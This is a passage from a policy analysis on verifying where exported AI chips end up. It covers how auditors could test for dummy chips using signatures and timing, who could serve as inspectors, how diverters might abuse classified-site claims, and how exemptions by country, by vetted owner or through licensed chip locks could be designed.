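Plugging in the auditor's own test device would break the draft's ban on unapproved software near the weights. The auditor could instead bring random numbers on paper, watch the staff enter them, and take away a printout of the chips' signatures. A signature is roughly 100 bytes, so the 59 tests that would probably expose a host with 5% dummy chips would produce only about 6 kB. But without timing the responses, the auditor couldn't rule out a hidden connection to chips somewhere else.

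Finding inspectors whom both countries accept is harder than equipping them. A government can clear its own citizens to enter its secret sites, but the country that exported the chips may not trust their findings, and the host won't readily clear foreigners. Allies might accept a joint team, or inspectors from a third country that both trust. Avellar and Grunewald regard on-site inspections as too costly for routine use and would keep them for high-risk exports. Regulators who followed that policy would have to make an exception for isolated sites.

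A diverter could also claim to run a classified site to keep ordinary inspectors out. Commerce should accept that claim only from the host government through official channels, not from the company that bought the chips.

### Exemptions

Some sites may be too sensitive for any of these arrangements, which is why even the supporter of licensing in the online exchange allowed for a separate path. How narrowly to define that path remains an open question.

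Exempting sites by country is the simplest option to administer, but also the easiest to abuse. If Commerce used its freedom to vary the rules by region and exempted Japan but not Malaysia, a smuggler would have a strong reason to set up the next shell company in Japan and ship the chips on from there.

Exempting particular owners is safer if somebody examines them first, and the US program for Data Center Validated End Users offers a model. The law firm King & Spalding explained in October 2024 that approved overseas data centers could receive advanced chips without an individual export license after a thorough review that included their physical security and cybersecurity. They couldn't use that authorization to pass the chips to anyone else in the same country, and could move them only to another approved location of their own.

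That restriction matters because an exemption that stayed with a trusted company's chips would be very valuable to whoever bought them used. A regulator could apply the same idea to licensing by exempting an approved owner's chips only at a named site. If the chips have locks, the regulator could issue long licenses instead of removing the locks. A stolen chip would then stop working once its license expired, whereas a chip without a lock would work indefinitely for any new owner.
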